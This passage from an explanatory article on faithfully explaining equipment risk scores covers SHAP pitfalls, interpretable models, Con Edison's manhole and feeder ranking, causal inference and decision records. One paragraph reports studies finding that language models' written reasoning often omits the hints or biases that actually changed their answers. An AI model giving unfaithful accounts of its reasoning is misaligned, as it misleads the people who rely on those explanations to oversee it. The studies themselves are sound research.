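Breaking the links can create the unreal combinations of readings mentioned earlier. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an input that is the product of two others. A compressor's pressure ratio is similar, since it equals the discharge pressure divided by the suction pressure. If the software takes the ratio from another machine but keeps the two pressures, the ratio no longer matches them. The training data contained no such case, so the model's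 output for it means little, but that output still goes into the average.

Keeping the links between inputs requires a second model of how they vary together, which can also be wrong. It also makes each input's share of the score depend on which columns are in the data. In the model with one vibration and one temperature sensor, vibration got 11 of the 21 points and temperature got 10. If the firm adds a duplicate temperature sensor, the machine and its score stay the same, but the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive gives vibration 13.3 points and each temperature sensor 3.8.

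Kumar and colleagues call the choice between keeping and breaking the links between inputs a catch-22. Chen and colleagues reply that each method suits a different purpose. In one experiment, they used a linear model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's leading factors to the average, one by one. The predicted risk fell much further when they had chosen the factors with the links broken. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a contribution calculated that way is exactly the change in log-odds from resetting the input. In their other experiment, which is better evidence, they simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes, and keeping the links recovered more of the 40. So a biologist looking for real mechanisms may want to keep the links, while someone checking a risk score should normally break them and group duplicate sensors together.

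### Which sensor the model happens to use

The model's choice between two matching sensors can be an accident of training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and free of ties. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on A, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on B. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Only a tie avoids the contradiction. They checked the proof by computer. (They use "complete" to mean that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, which has nothing to do with adding up to the score.)

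Their survey of 77 public datasets examined rankings of average importance rather than explanations of single scores. Retraining produced unstable rankings in 68% of the datasets, and the survey probably missed some cases. They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and leaves interchangeable inputs roughly tied. A firm that does this should also average those models' scores, so that the explanation describes the same models that produced the score.

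### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They cared about which factors ranked highest, their order and their direction, and almost none compared the attribution values. One of the study's measures is the proportion of top factors that two lists have in common. The compressor's two columns have only one of their top two factors in common, vibration.

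The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the participant used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

As the earlier comparison showed, explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right, because they can share a bad assumption. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This helps if the resulting model is easier to explain, but a firm would still have to check that the agreed factors drive the score.

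### Zero credit for the deciding factor

Even Shapley values that are computed exactly can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that an input that matters to a prediction can get a value of zero while an irrelevant input gets a nonzero value. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with only two inputs, which is easier to follow if its numbers are rescaled to describe a pump.

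A pump in bypass mode scores 20%, whatever its vibration. In normal service it scores 25% if vibration is high and 5% if it is not. The four combinations of mode and vibration level are equally common, so the baseline is 17.5%. For a pump in bypass mode with high vibration, counting the bypass first raises the expected score from 17.5% to 20%. Counting vibration first raises it to 22.5%, and the bypass then lowers it to 20%. The bypass contributes +2.5 points in one order and −2.5 in the other, so its Shapley value is zero. Vibration has a Shapley value of 2.5 points, although reducing vibration would not change this pump's score.

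One defence of Shapley values is that they were never meant to identify the inputs that determine a prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that a zero for a crucial input would mislead a decision-maker however the value is interpreted. The defence is mathematically sound but of little use on a plant floor, where people would take a zero to mean that they can ignore the bypass.

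The critics would keep Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to SHAP valuing a set of known inputs by the average score given those inputs. Létoffé and colleagues instead base the value on whether fixing the inputs guarantees the prediction. In the simplest version, a set gets 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so the bypass gets all the credit and vibration gets none. The drawback is that the contributions no longer add up to the percentage-point difference between the baseline and the score.

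### Positive credit when the score would fall

A positive attribution does not mean that raising the input would raise the score. Suppose a model's only input is vibration. It scores a machine at 2% at the fleet average of 3 mm/s, 30% at 6 mm/s and 23% at 7 mm/s, perhaps because crews usually stop a machine that shakes that much before it breaks down. At 7 mm/s, vibration accounts for all 21 points above the 2% baseline, but an operator who reduced it to 6 mm/s would see the score rise to 30%.

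Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that any attribution method that is complete and treats additive models one input at a time, as SHAP does, can mislead about the effect of a small change in an input. The attribution depends partly on the baseline cases, which may be far from the machine in question. If the type of model is flexible enough, one can give an input any attribution by changing the model's behaviour elsewhere while leaving its behaviour near the machine unchanged. Without further knowledge of the model, using the attribution to tell whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the score is therefore no better than guessing at random.

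That is a worst case, and real models might behave better. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the attributions showed how the output responded when an input changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

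A fair defense of SHAP is that it explains how far a score is from a baseline, and that people who want to know the effect of a small change should calculate it directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same. They estimate that about 20,000 runs of a fairly smooth model would usually show whether it is sensitive to small changes in any of ten inputs. The theorem does not apply to linear models. An additive model with curves can have the same dip between 6 and 7 mm/s, but an engineer who plots the curve will see it.

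Explanations can also go wrong on purpose. Sarpong and Commey warn that people can manipulate attributions while barely changing the predictions.

### Removing, repeating and planting

The most direct check of faithfulness is to change a factor and rescore the machine. If temperature added 0.9 to the compressor's log-odds, resetting it to normal should lower the score from 23.1% to 10.9%. In an additive model, a factor's contribution should equal the change in log-odds exactly, but a Shapley value need not if the inputs interact. Resetting a few factors from the bottom of the list is also useful. If the score falls just as far, it does not depend mainly on the factors at the top.

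Some researchers remove an input and retrain the model, but this doesn't test whether the original model's score depended on that input. If a firm removed sensor A and retrained, the new model would use sensor B and perform just as well. The firm can therefore manage without A, even though the old model's score of 23.1% depended on it.

If repeating the calculation for the same model and machine gives a different result, that points to sampling error, and the software should use more samples. If the list of factors changes when the readings change by less than the sensors' error, nobody should rely on its order. Retraining the model shows whether the order arose by chance. Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least five models and comparing the average difference in importance between two inputs with its standard error. If that difference is less than about twice the standard error,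 the firm should treat the two inputs as tied.

A planted fault tests every step from the sensor readings to the screen. An engineer can take a recording of a healthy week, add 4 mm/s to the vibration readings and check whether vibration tops the list of factors. This also catches mistakes that rescoring can miss, such as a display that shows vibration's contribution beside the label for pressure.

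*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test of this kind on data from a small but realistic water-treatment plant. The plant has 51 sensors and actuators, and the data include 41 staged attacks with known targets. Each method was scored on the share of true targets it ranked in its top three. KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent, scored 0.055, slightly below the 0.059 expected from picking three at random.

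Their own method scored 0.537. It finds normal periods in which the other sensors behaved as they do now, and replaces one sensor's readings with those from the matching periods. The more this changes the anomaly score, the more the method attributes the score to that sensor. On data from a computer network with ten measurements, the better of its two versions scored 0.956, against 0.311 for KernelSHAP and 0.3 for random picks. They also tested it on a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, where it consistently identified the faults they had planted.

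The comparison counts against using KernelSHAP to find faults, but it does not prove that KernelSHAP was unfaithful to the detector. An attack on one valve can disturb several tanks downstream. If the detector reacted mainly to the tanks, a faithful explanation would list the tanks and do badly in the comparison. Resetting the listed sensors and rescoring would show whether the detector or the explanation had failed.

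Sometimes there is no known fault to compare against. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses artificial signals in which the researchers placed the distinguishing features, so it can check removal tests against known answers. *LiteInception* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in light aircraft, runs four attribution methods and cross-checks the sensors and moments they pick out. The check covers 30 examples of each fault, all correctly classified by the model, so it leaves out wrong diagnoses, where a mechanic most needs to know whether an explanation is faithful.

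### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Most of these checks are unnecessary with an interpretable model because the explanation is the calculation that produced the score. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

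1. When the stakes are high, people need an explanation that is right about the case in front of them.
2. An explanation calculated separately from an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, it could replace it.
3. For structured data with meaningful inputs, someone who makes the effort can usually find an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore rest on interpretable models wherever one is accurate enough.

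The second premise works well against methods that copy the model. Rudin points out that a copy which agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. The premise works less well against Shapley values, which don't try to reproduce the model's output for new cases; the problem with them is that people use them to answer the wrong question. The premise doesn't apply to rescoring, because running an opaque model again with a normal temperature as input shows exactly what the model would score in that case, though only in that case.

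The third premise is well supported for tabular data. AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022) reports Rudin's account of a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. Her team tried models from the most basic to the most powerful and found no difference in performance. If the electricity company had acted on the riskiest 10% of manholes, it could have prevented up to 44% of the incidents in the test period. The additive models described earlier have also matched leading opaque methods on suitable data.

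Rudin also gives a theoretical reason. When many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Caraker and colleagues' theorem starts from a similar fact, but its result is less comfortable. Although a scorecard faithfully shows why it gave a pump 23%, an equally accurate one might have given that pump the same score for other reasons.

### The case for opaque models

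The third premise is weakest for sounds, images and long sensor records. Elrashid and colleagues turn each clip of the planer into a grid of 80 frequencies by 401 moments, or 32,080 numbers. The loudness of one frequency for a fraction of a second means nothing by itself, so a scorecard with a line for each number would be inaccurate and unreadable. Rudin accepted the general point in her talk, saying that neural networks were the only technique that worked on raw data, while all methods performed similarly on tables.

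There is sometimes a middle option between a scorecard and a network that nobody can check. Elrashid and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained to fill in hidden patches of sound. The second network is still opaque, but it produced more faithful explanations with every explanation method they tried. Over five training runs, the ordinary network ranked a faulty clip above a normal one 88.5% of the time on average, and the second network did so 86.4% of the time. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the training that improved the explanations may have reduced accuracy little or not at all.

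For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples and adds up the similarities. A firm could do something similar with sound by using a neural network to detect a bearing tone and an additive model to combine that tone with temperature and maintenance history. An engineer could follow the additive model's calculation exactly but would still have to test whether the network detects bearing tones. Hamilton and Ali favour combining learned models with explicit engineering rules, partly because software can then flag predictions that break the rules.

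The earlier advice to try an additive model first applies to a score built from a few dozen readings. For raw vibration or sound, an opaque model will often predict failures better. Missing a fire is far worse than giving an awkward explanation, so the firm should use the opaque model and work on testing its explanations.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a list of each factor's contribution to the score into a paragraph that an operator can read quickly, and anyone with the list can check the text against it. If the firm asks for an explanation without supplying a list, the model can still write a fluent paragraph, but there is nothing to check it against.

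If the language model makes the judgement itself, its stated reasons are poor evidence of what produced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)", and biases of this kind reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering. When a hint in the question changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates may no longer apply, but a firm should not assume the problem has gone away.

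An explanation is easier to check if a separate model calculates the score and the language model only describes the stored contributions, because a program can then compare the text with the numbers. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) did this for descriptions of SHAP values in *How good is my story?*. They extracted the rank, direction and value that each text gave to each factor and checked them against the original list. Some of the texts contained invented content.

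The safest approach is to tie every sentence of the explanation to a stored value. The language model writes the sentence and identifies the value it is based on, and ordinary software inserts the number. A checker then rejects any sentence whose stored value is missing or contradicts it.

| Sentence | Stored value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration contributed most to the score. | +1.6, the largest of four | Accept |
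| High temperature multiplied the odds of a breakdown by about 2.5. | +0.9, and e^0.9 is about 2.5 | Accept |
| The new seal raised the risk. | −0.4 | Reject: wrong direction |
| A worn bearing is causing the vibration. | None | Reject: no stored value |

The check shows only that the text matches the list. If the list assigns half of temperature's contribution to a sensor that the model never used, the paragraph will repeat the mistake. The rejected sentence about the bearing may be true, and it may be the one the maintenance planner most wants to read, but no stored contribution can confirm it.

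## When a contributing factor is not a cause

The sentence "a worn bearing is causing the vibration" is about the machine, while a list of contributions is about the model. Someone who has to do something about a risky compressor needs to answer three questions:

- What raised the score?
- What is causing the danger?
- What action would reduce the danger?

A faithful explanation of a risk score shows only what raised the score, not what is causing the danger or what to do about it. For example, vibration may have raised a compressor's score while a worn bearing is causing the danger, and the best action for now may be to run the compressor at a lower load until a crew can replace the bearing.

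### Overdue maintenance on old machines

Overdue maintenance adds 0.7 to the compressor's log-odds, which doubles the odds of a breakdown. A planner could easily conclude that servicing the machine would halve them. But suppose that crews tend to leave older compressors until last, that older compressors break down more often, and that a late service makes no difference to either group. The records for 10,000 compressor-weeks might then look like this:

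| Breakdowns | Maintenance overdue | Maintenance up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Older compressors | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Newer compressors | 5 of 500 (1%) | 55 of 5,500 (1%) |
| All compressors | 95 of 3,500 (2.7%) | 85 of 6,500 (1.3%) |

Across the fleet, compressors with overdue maintenance break down about twice as often, but only because most of them are old. A model with no column for age would give overdue maintenance a contribution of about +0.7. That explanation would be faithful to the model, since a service would lower this compressor's score from 23% to 13%, but the compressor would be just as likely to break down.

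The firm could then make things worse by trusting the new score. A service would lower a compressor's score from 15% to 8%, below the 10% threshold, so the firm would cancel an inspection that the machine still needed.

Adding age to the model would fix this example, but adding inputs can also hide a real cause. Suppose skipped oil changes do wear out bearings, and worn bearings vibrate. If the model already has the vibration reading, overdue maintenance may contribute almost nothing to the score, even though it caused the wear. The real effect of maintenance could therefore be smaller or larger than +0.7, and rescoring the machine won't show which.

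The cause of a breakdown matters when someone has to choose a remedy, but some decisions can be made without knowing it. A planner choosing ten compressors to inspect only needs to know which ones are most likely to break down, and overdue maintenance is a good clue even if it doesn't cause the breakdowns.

### Con Edison's trouble tickets

Con Edison, New York's electricity company, has had to make both kinds of decision about its manholes, which give access to its underground cables. When the insulation on a low-voltage cable breaks down, it can catch fire or fill the manhole with gas that explodes. In the late 1990s, the company suspected that its old records could help predict these failures, and in 2004 it began working with Columbia University to find out. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (2012), recall that many of the company's engineers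 did not think anyone could realistically predict manhole events.

Steve Ierome believed that even minor trouble in a manhole was a warning of serious trouble later. To test this, the Columbia team had to use the company's trouble tickets, the notes dispatchers type while directing repair crews. According to *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014), the team at first could not read the tickets and did not trust them. Dispatchers had written "service box", a type of manhole, in at least 38 different ways.

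Each ticket had a code for the type of trouble, but the codes were a poor guide to how serious an event was. The free text was more reliable. Software sorted the tickets into serious events, possible warnings and irrelevant ones, using clues such as the length of the text and any mention of cable sizes, which suggested that a crew had replaced a cable. The researchers accepted a ticket's location only if its street address was within 200 metres of the manhole named on the ticket. The cable records came from the accounting department, and only about half of them matched a manhole at first. Corrections raised this to about three-quarters.

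The model was much simpler than the preparation. It multiplied each fact about a manhole by a weight and added up the results:

f(x) = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ

There were hundreds of these facts, such as the number of serious events that had started in the manhole, the number of main cables and whether the cover had vents. To set the weights, the researchers minimised

Σₖ ( Σᵢ e^(−[f(xᵢ) − f(xₖ)]) )^p,

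where i runs over the manholes that had a serious event in the training year and k over those that did not. A term is large when a manhole without an event outranks one that had an event. Raising p increases the penalty for mistakes near the top of the list, which is where crews look first. The method produces a ranking, so a manhole's score is not a probability.

Ierome was right about past events, which were among the most influential factors, along with the number and age of the cables. *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (Isaac, Ierome and colleagues, 2010) reports that the company was already using the rankings to help set repair priorities. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues attribute the model's success mainly to the data preparation, not the choice of algorithm.

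The engineers had hoped for predictions over about 60 days. But insulation can take months or years to fail, and the team could not tell from the early data when within 60 days an event would happen, so they chose a one-year period instead. *Reactive point processes* (2015) describes a later model that returned to shorter-term prediction, using 213,504 records covering 53,525 manholes. The model estimates how quickly the influence of a past event or inspection fades.

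### The Bronx blind test

Con Edison tested the ranking on the Bronx, which has 27,212 manholes. The researchers ranked them without access to data from 2009, and the company then checked the list against that year's fires and explosions.

| Position in the ranking | Manholes | Had a serious event | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2,721 | 8 | 0.29% |
| Next 10% | 2,721 | 2 | 0.07% |
| Remaining 80% | 21,770 | 8 | 0.04% |

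The top 10% contained 8 of the 18 manholes that had serious events (44%). About two would be expected by chance, and eight or more would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tries. The ranking clearly worked, but 18 events are too few to measure how well. The long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 69%.

A manhole in the top group was about seven times as likely as one outside it to have a serious event that year, but its risk was still only about 1 in 340.

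Acting on the top group could therefore have prevented at most 44% of the incidents. The actual number depends on what inspectors could have found and fixed.

### The report card

Con Edison wanted the model to be intuitive as well as accurate. Radeva, Rudin and colleagues (2010) explain in *Report cards for manholes* that a case study of a single manhole used to take several days and was still incomplete. They built a tool that assembled the records automatically, and the company's staff called the result a "report card".

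A published example card describes a manhole in Chinatown. It lists 14 trouble tickets from 1996 to 2009, and the manhole was the source of the trouble in 10 of them. It then lists five inspections, four of which led to repairs or a recommendation for more work, and eight sets of cables installed between 1931 and 2004. The card does not include the model's weights, so an engineer could see why the manhole ranked high but could not recalculate its rank.

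The manhole ranked higher because of its old tickets, which are evidence of damaged insulation. The damaged insulation, not the tickets, causes fires. The tickets are enough to justify sending an inspector to look for the damage.

The cable dates are easier to misread because they seem to suggest a remedy. At least 5% of Manhattan's low-voltage cables date from before 1930, and many still work reliably. Rudin and colleagues reported in a 2014 paper that age was not the most important factor, and that replacing only the oldest cables would not be the best strategy. In a 2015 story in the Lincoln Daily News, Rudin warned against spending too much money and effort replacing cables.

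### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

The report cards also helped the team find facts that only seemed to predict events. The worst examples came from the way the company kept its data.

Neutral cables are ground wires that normally carry no current. Manholes with a high proportion of them were more likely to have had a serious event, but only because crews often added neutral cables after such events. The cable records were a recent snapshot, so the data for a model trained on an earlier year's events would include cables installed in response to those events. Rudin and colleagues therefore did not use neutral cables to predict failures. If they had, a faithful explanation would have listed neutral cables as a reason for concern, and anyone who removed the cables in response would have undone part of the repair.

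A similar error affected the project's work on feeders, the high-voltage cables that carry power from substations to local transformers. Some feeder component records used New York time and others used Greenwich Mean Time, and it was not always clear which. As a result, some models made perfect predictions by detecting the consequences of a failure. Suppose a feeder fails at 2 p.m. in winter and its load drops to zero a minute later. If the failure log uses Greenwich time and the load data uses New York time, the failure is recorded at 7 p.m. and the drop in load appears to come about five hours before it. A model trained on these records would learn to treat a sudden loss of load as a strong predictor of failure.

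A factor's name can also be wrong. The company had no direct record of who made each cable joint, so the researchers inferred the manufacturer from the installation date and the purchasing policy at the time. If a model of these joints listed the manufacturer as a factor, the real reason might be age, or anything else that changed when the policy did.

Rescoring would not have caught any of these errors, because the scores did depend on the misleading inputs. To catch them, someone had to know when crews add neutral cables, which clock a database uses and where the manufacturer's name came from. An interpretable model makes these errors easier to find, because an engineer can see a suspicious input and ask about it. A suspiciously perfect result is also a reason to check the inputs.

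A factor can be hard to interpret even when the data are correct. The feeder model, which was rebuilt every four hours, went into use in July 2008. By then, more than 60% of failures occurred on the 15% of feeders it ranked as riskiest, up from less than 30% in 2005. Recent electrical disturbances were the most influential factors in both hot and snowy weather. A disturbance might damage a feeder, or it might be the first sign of existing damage. The difference hardly matters to an operator deciding which feeder to watch, but an engineer deciding whether to spend money on preventing disturbances needs to know which it is.

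### Testing the remedy

Causal claims usually start from engineering knowledge. For instance, road salt damages underground equipment, which can lead to manhole events. T&D World's *Con Edison Going to Vented Manhole Covers to Lessen Road Salt Damage* reports that Con Edison has installed more than 121,000 vented covers, which let gas escape if the wiring starts to smoke or burn. The covers can help keep a burning cable from causing an explosion even though they don't remove the salt or repair the insulation, so an action can be useful without removing the original cause.

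However, a plausible mechanism is not enough to establish a cause. Con Edison used to test its feeders with a high direct-current voltage, on the theory that weak parts would fail during the test instead of in service. But the test also stressed the feeders, which could itself cause failures. Rudin and colleagues compared the tested feeders with others that the company had rated equally unhealthy but not tested, and found that the tested feeders did no better. Con Edison then introduced an alternating-current test. As engineers refined it, the feeders given this test came to do better than the untested ones.

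Because treatment was not randomised, the researchers compared treated and untreated items with similar propensity scores, which estimate how likely each item was to be treated given its records. This removes bias from recorded differences, but not from differences the records leave out.

They evaluated manhole repairs in the same way. Among the 5,000 manholes that the model ranked as most vulnerable, those that received urgent repairs had 25% fewer events, serious or minor, than similar manholes that did not. The hidden bias here probably makes the repairs look less effective than they are, because inspectors order urgent work when they see damage, and some of that damage would not have been in the earlier records. Passonneau, Tomar and colleagues (2012), in *Multivariate assessment of a repair program for a New York City electrical grid*, built a separate propensity model for each year,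 because the company tended to inspect known trouble spots first. They found that repairs did more good early in the five-year inspection cycle, as one would expect if the worst manholes were inspected first.

In the most vulnerable group, manholes where inspectors had recommended major structural work were more than one and a half times as likely to have a serious event as similar manholes without such a recommendation. This is good evidence that the inspectors could recognise a dangerous manhole. The researchers took it as evidence that the company needed to complete the work, but finding out whether the work would make a manhole safe requires comparing manholes where crews carried it out with manholes where they did not.

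The researchers compared the same manholes before and after they were fitted with vented covers. The yearly probability of a serious event fell from 1.58% to 0.74%, and venting a neighbouring manhole reduced a manhole's probability by about 20%. The drop is too large to be chance, but inspections and repairs were increasing over the same years. If the company gave priority to manholes that had just had trouble, some of the improvement would have happened anyway, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one. The covers probably did help, because there is a clear physical reason for them to work, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

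The size of the effect on neighbours matters because the company planned around it. Con Edison proposed to spend $52.8 million on covers from 2013 to 2017. The researchers used the effect to design a plan in which every manhole in Manhattan either had a vented cover or was next to one that did, which avoided 15,865 immediate replacements. If venting a neighbour helps less than they estimated, some manholes are less protected under the plan than they seem.

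The 2014 paper says that controlled experiments were impossible because the grid needs constant maintenance. This seems too strong. Con Edison inspects every manhole at least once every five years, so it could have randomly chosen which of several similarly ranked manholes to inspect first. Every manhole would still have been inspected, and the company would have had a much better estimate of the effect of inspections.

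### Causal models

When a firm can't run an experiment, it can use a causal model, which states what affects what and calculates the result of an action. The standard notation distinguishes between seeing and doing. P(F | m) is the probability of failure among machines whose maintenance happens to be in state m. P(F | do(m)) is the probability if the firm puts every machine in that state. If age (a) is the only thing that affects both maintenance and failure, then

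P(F | do(m)) = Σₐ P(F | m, a) × P(a).

In the compressor example, older machines account for 40% of the compressor-weeks. If maintenance were overdue on every machine, the breakdown rate would be (0.4 × 3%) + (0.6 × 1%), or 1.8%, and it would be the same if maintenance were up to date on every machine. Servicing therefore has no effect on the breakdown rate, although the simple comparison gave 2.7% when maintenance was overdue and 1.3% when it was up to date.

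The arithmetic is easy, but the assumption about age is harder to justify. For example, compressors at remote sites may be serviced late and also run in dustier air. The analyst would then have to adjust for location too, and if nobody recorded the dust or the location, the formula would give a wrong answer with no warning. If poor maintenance causes breakdowns by wearing out the bearing, an analyst measuring the full effect of maintenance should not adjust for vibration, because that would remove part of the effect.

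The arrows in a Bayesian network don't necessarily represent causes. With only two variables, a network with an arrow from wear to vibration and one with the arrow reversed can fit the same records equally well. Determining the direction requires outside knowledge, such as an engineer's understanding of bearings or the result of an intervention.

Using the predictive model to compare remedies skips the question of whether a contributing factor is a cause. For example, Con Edison and Columbia built a prototype planning tool that estimated a feeder's average time between failures before and after a proposed upgrade. For one feeder in Brooklyn, it estimated that replacing 34 of the riskiest sections of old paper-insulated cable, at a cost of about $650,000, would raise that average from 140 to 192 days.

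This estimate describes how the prediction would change if the feeder's data changed. The feeder itself would improve as much only if the paper-insulated sections are causing the failures and the new sections don't introduce other problems. The joints that connect paper-insulated cable to modern cable cause a disproportionate number of failures, and replacing one section in the middle of an old run could create two such joints. Repaired feeders were also more likely to fail for about six weeks after an outage. A planner could still use the tool to draw up a shortlist, but should ask an engineer about the joints before spending the money.

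The same caution applies to the team's simulation of inspection policies. In its preliminary results, a four-year cycle prevents about 100 more events a year than a six-year cycle and requires about 4,000 more inspections, or 40 extra inspections for each event prevented. The accuracy of these figures depends on the estimated effect of an inspection.

### How often studies look for causes

Most industrial research on explaining risk still deals with associations. Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Data-driven human error accident risk control* (2026), reviewed 95 journal articles on using data to prevent accidents caused by human error, in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and manufacturing. Only 21% explicitly used causal inference. The review excluded studies that considered only statistical associations, so the share in the wider literature is probably lower. The figure is only a rough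 guide to research on machines, because physical knowledge about causes can contribute more to explaining equipment failure than human error.

The review found that SHAP and LIME were the most common ways of explaining opaque models. These methods can identify operator fatigue or poor lighting as important to a prediction, but they don't explain how such conditions interact or how an accident develops from them. Interest in Bayesian networks and causal diagrams has grown since 2020. More realistic versions of these models are much harder to build and run, and researchers often go back to simple linear assumptions.

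Because serious accidents are rare, researchers often add artificial ones to their data so that a model has enough examples to learn from. Li and colleagues warn that these artificial accidents can match the statistics of real ones but place an effect before its cause. In that case, a faithful explanation of the resulting model would describe accidents that could not happen.

Fewer than 5% of the studies addressed both explanation and risk control. A safety manager can therefore find plenty of research on which factors predict an accident, but very little that also tests whether changing those factors would prevent one.

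## What to record, and what the record can prove

To learn whether acting on a risk score prevents breakdowns, a firm has to know what it did about each score and why. A decision record stores a score's inputs and contributing factors, what appeared on the screen, and what the person deciding did and why. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that organisations usually keep the evidence for a decision and its result, but less often the step between them. For the compressor, the firm might have a vibration history and a repair bill, but no record of whether the planner had seen the 23% or had sent a crew for some other reason.

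### A record for the compressor

Suppose the compressor gets its score on a Monday morning and a maintenance planner accepts the alert. A complete record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Event and threshold | Breakdown within seven days; inspect at 10% or more | Gives the score its meaning |
| Time (UTC) | 2 November 2026: readings 06:00, score 06:01, alert opened 06:40, decision 06:55 | Shows what the planner could have known, and how long she took |
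| Input values | Vibration 7 mm/s; discharge temperature 112 °C; maintenance 40 days overdue; seal replaced 12 days ago | Lets someone rerun the model |
| Input quality | Vibration sensor checked in May, no gaps; one missing temperature reading, filled with the previous one | Helps tell a bad reading from a bad machine |
| Model version | Compressor model 3.2, with its software and processor | Identifies the calculation |
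| Baseline | Average compressor in October 2026: −4.0, or 1.8% | Fixes what the contributions are measured from |
| Score | −1.2, or 23.1% | The number at issue |
| Contributions | Vibration +1.6, temperature +0.9, overdue maintenance +0.7, new seal −0.4 | Account for the score |
| Display | "23%: inspect", with the first three factors but not the seal | Shows what the planner saw |
| Person | Maintenance planner; can order inspections and request a lower load, but cannot stop the plant | Shows who decided, and within what limits |
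| Action | Accepted the alert; ordered an inspection for Tuesday and asked the control room to cut the load to 80% | Links the score to what happened next |
| Reason | "Vibration rising since Thursday. No crew free today." | Lets others judge the decision |
| Outcome (added later) | Load cut on Monday at 07:20; technician replaced a worn bearing on Tuesday; no breakdown by 9 November | Allows the firm to learn from the case |

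The display needs its own row because the planner could act only on what she saw. The model's score reflected the new seal, but the screen didn't show it. An investigator who had only the list of contributions would wrongly assume that the planner knew about the seal.

The planner writes the reason in their own words. Rudin and colleagues found dispatchers' free text more reliable than their codes, and concluded that asking operators to choose a category under time pressure is not practical.

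A record of a planner's request for a lower load does not prove that the control room received the request, that the operator changed the setting or that the load on the meter fell. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes an experimental format for AI records, with separate entries for the decision, the instruction, the execution and the observed effect.

Published guidance covers parts of this table. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, advise firms with a predictive maintenance system to log its timestamps, inputs and outputs, and to identify the AI separately from any human user. Such a log records what the model received and produced, but not what the planner saw or the reason for her decision.

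A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), also covers people's actions. Its example log entries include users overriding the system and operators adding notes by hand. It deals with time zones too, the detail that caused problems in some of Con Edison's feeder models. The draft largely lets firms choose which events to log based on their assessment of risk. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 but was not yet finished, so details may have changed.

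### Storing the contributions straight away

If a firm saves space by keeping only the inputs and calculating the factors on request, the results could differ from what the planner saw. For example, if the fleet's average vibration rises from 3 to 5 mm/s over the following year, the same readings from the same Monday would give a different list of factors, even if nothing else has changed, including the model.

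| | Baseline | Vibration | Temperature | Maintenance | Seal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated in November 2026 | −4.0 | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Calculated a year later | −3.2 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The score is 23.1% both times, but temperature has replaced vibration as the leading factor. An investigator working from the second row might ask why the planner didn't have the cooling checked first.

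Retraining can change the list too. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) compared the attributions of 45 pairs of model versions on standard public datasets. In five pairs, where the update was nearly cosmetic, the ten leading factors stayed the same. Structural changes, such as allowing deeper decision trees, could considerably change how much credit each factor received. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a similar check that measures how much the explanation of one fixed case changes as a firm retrains its model.

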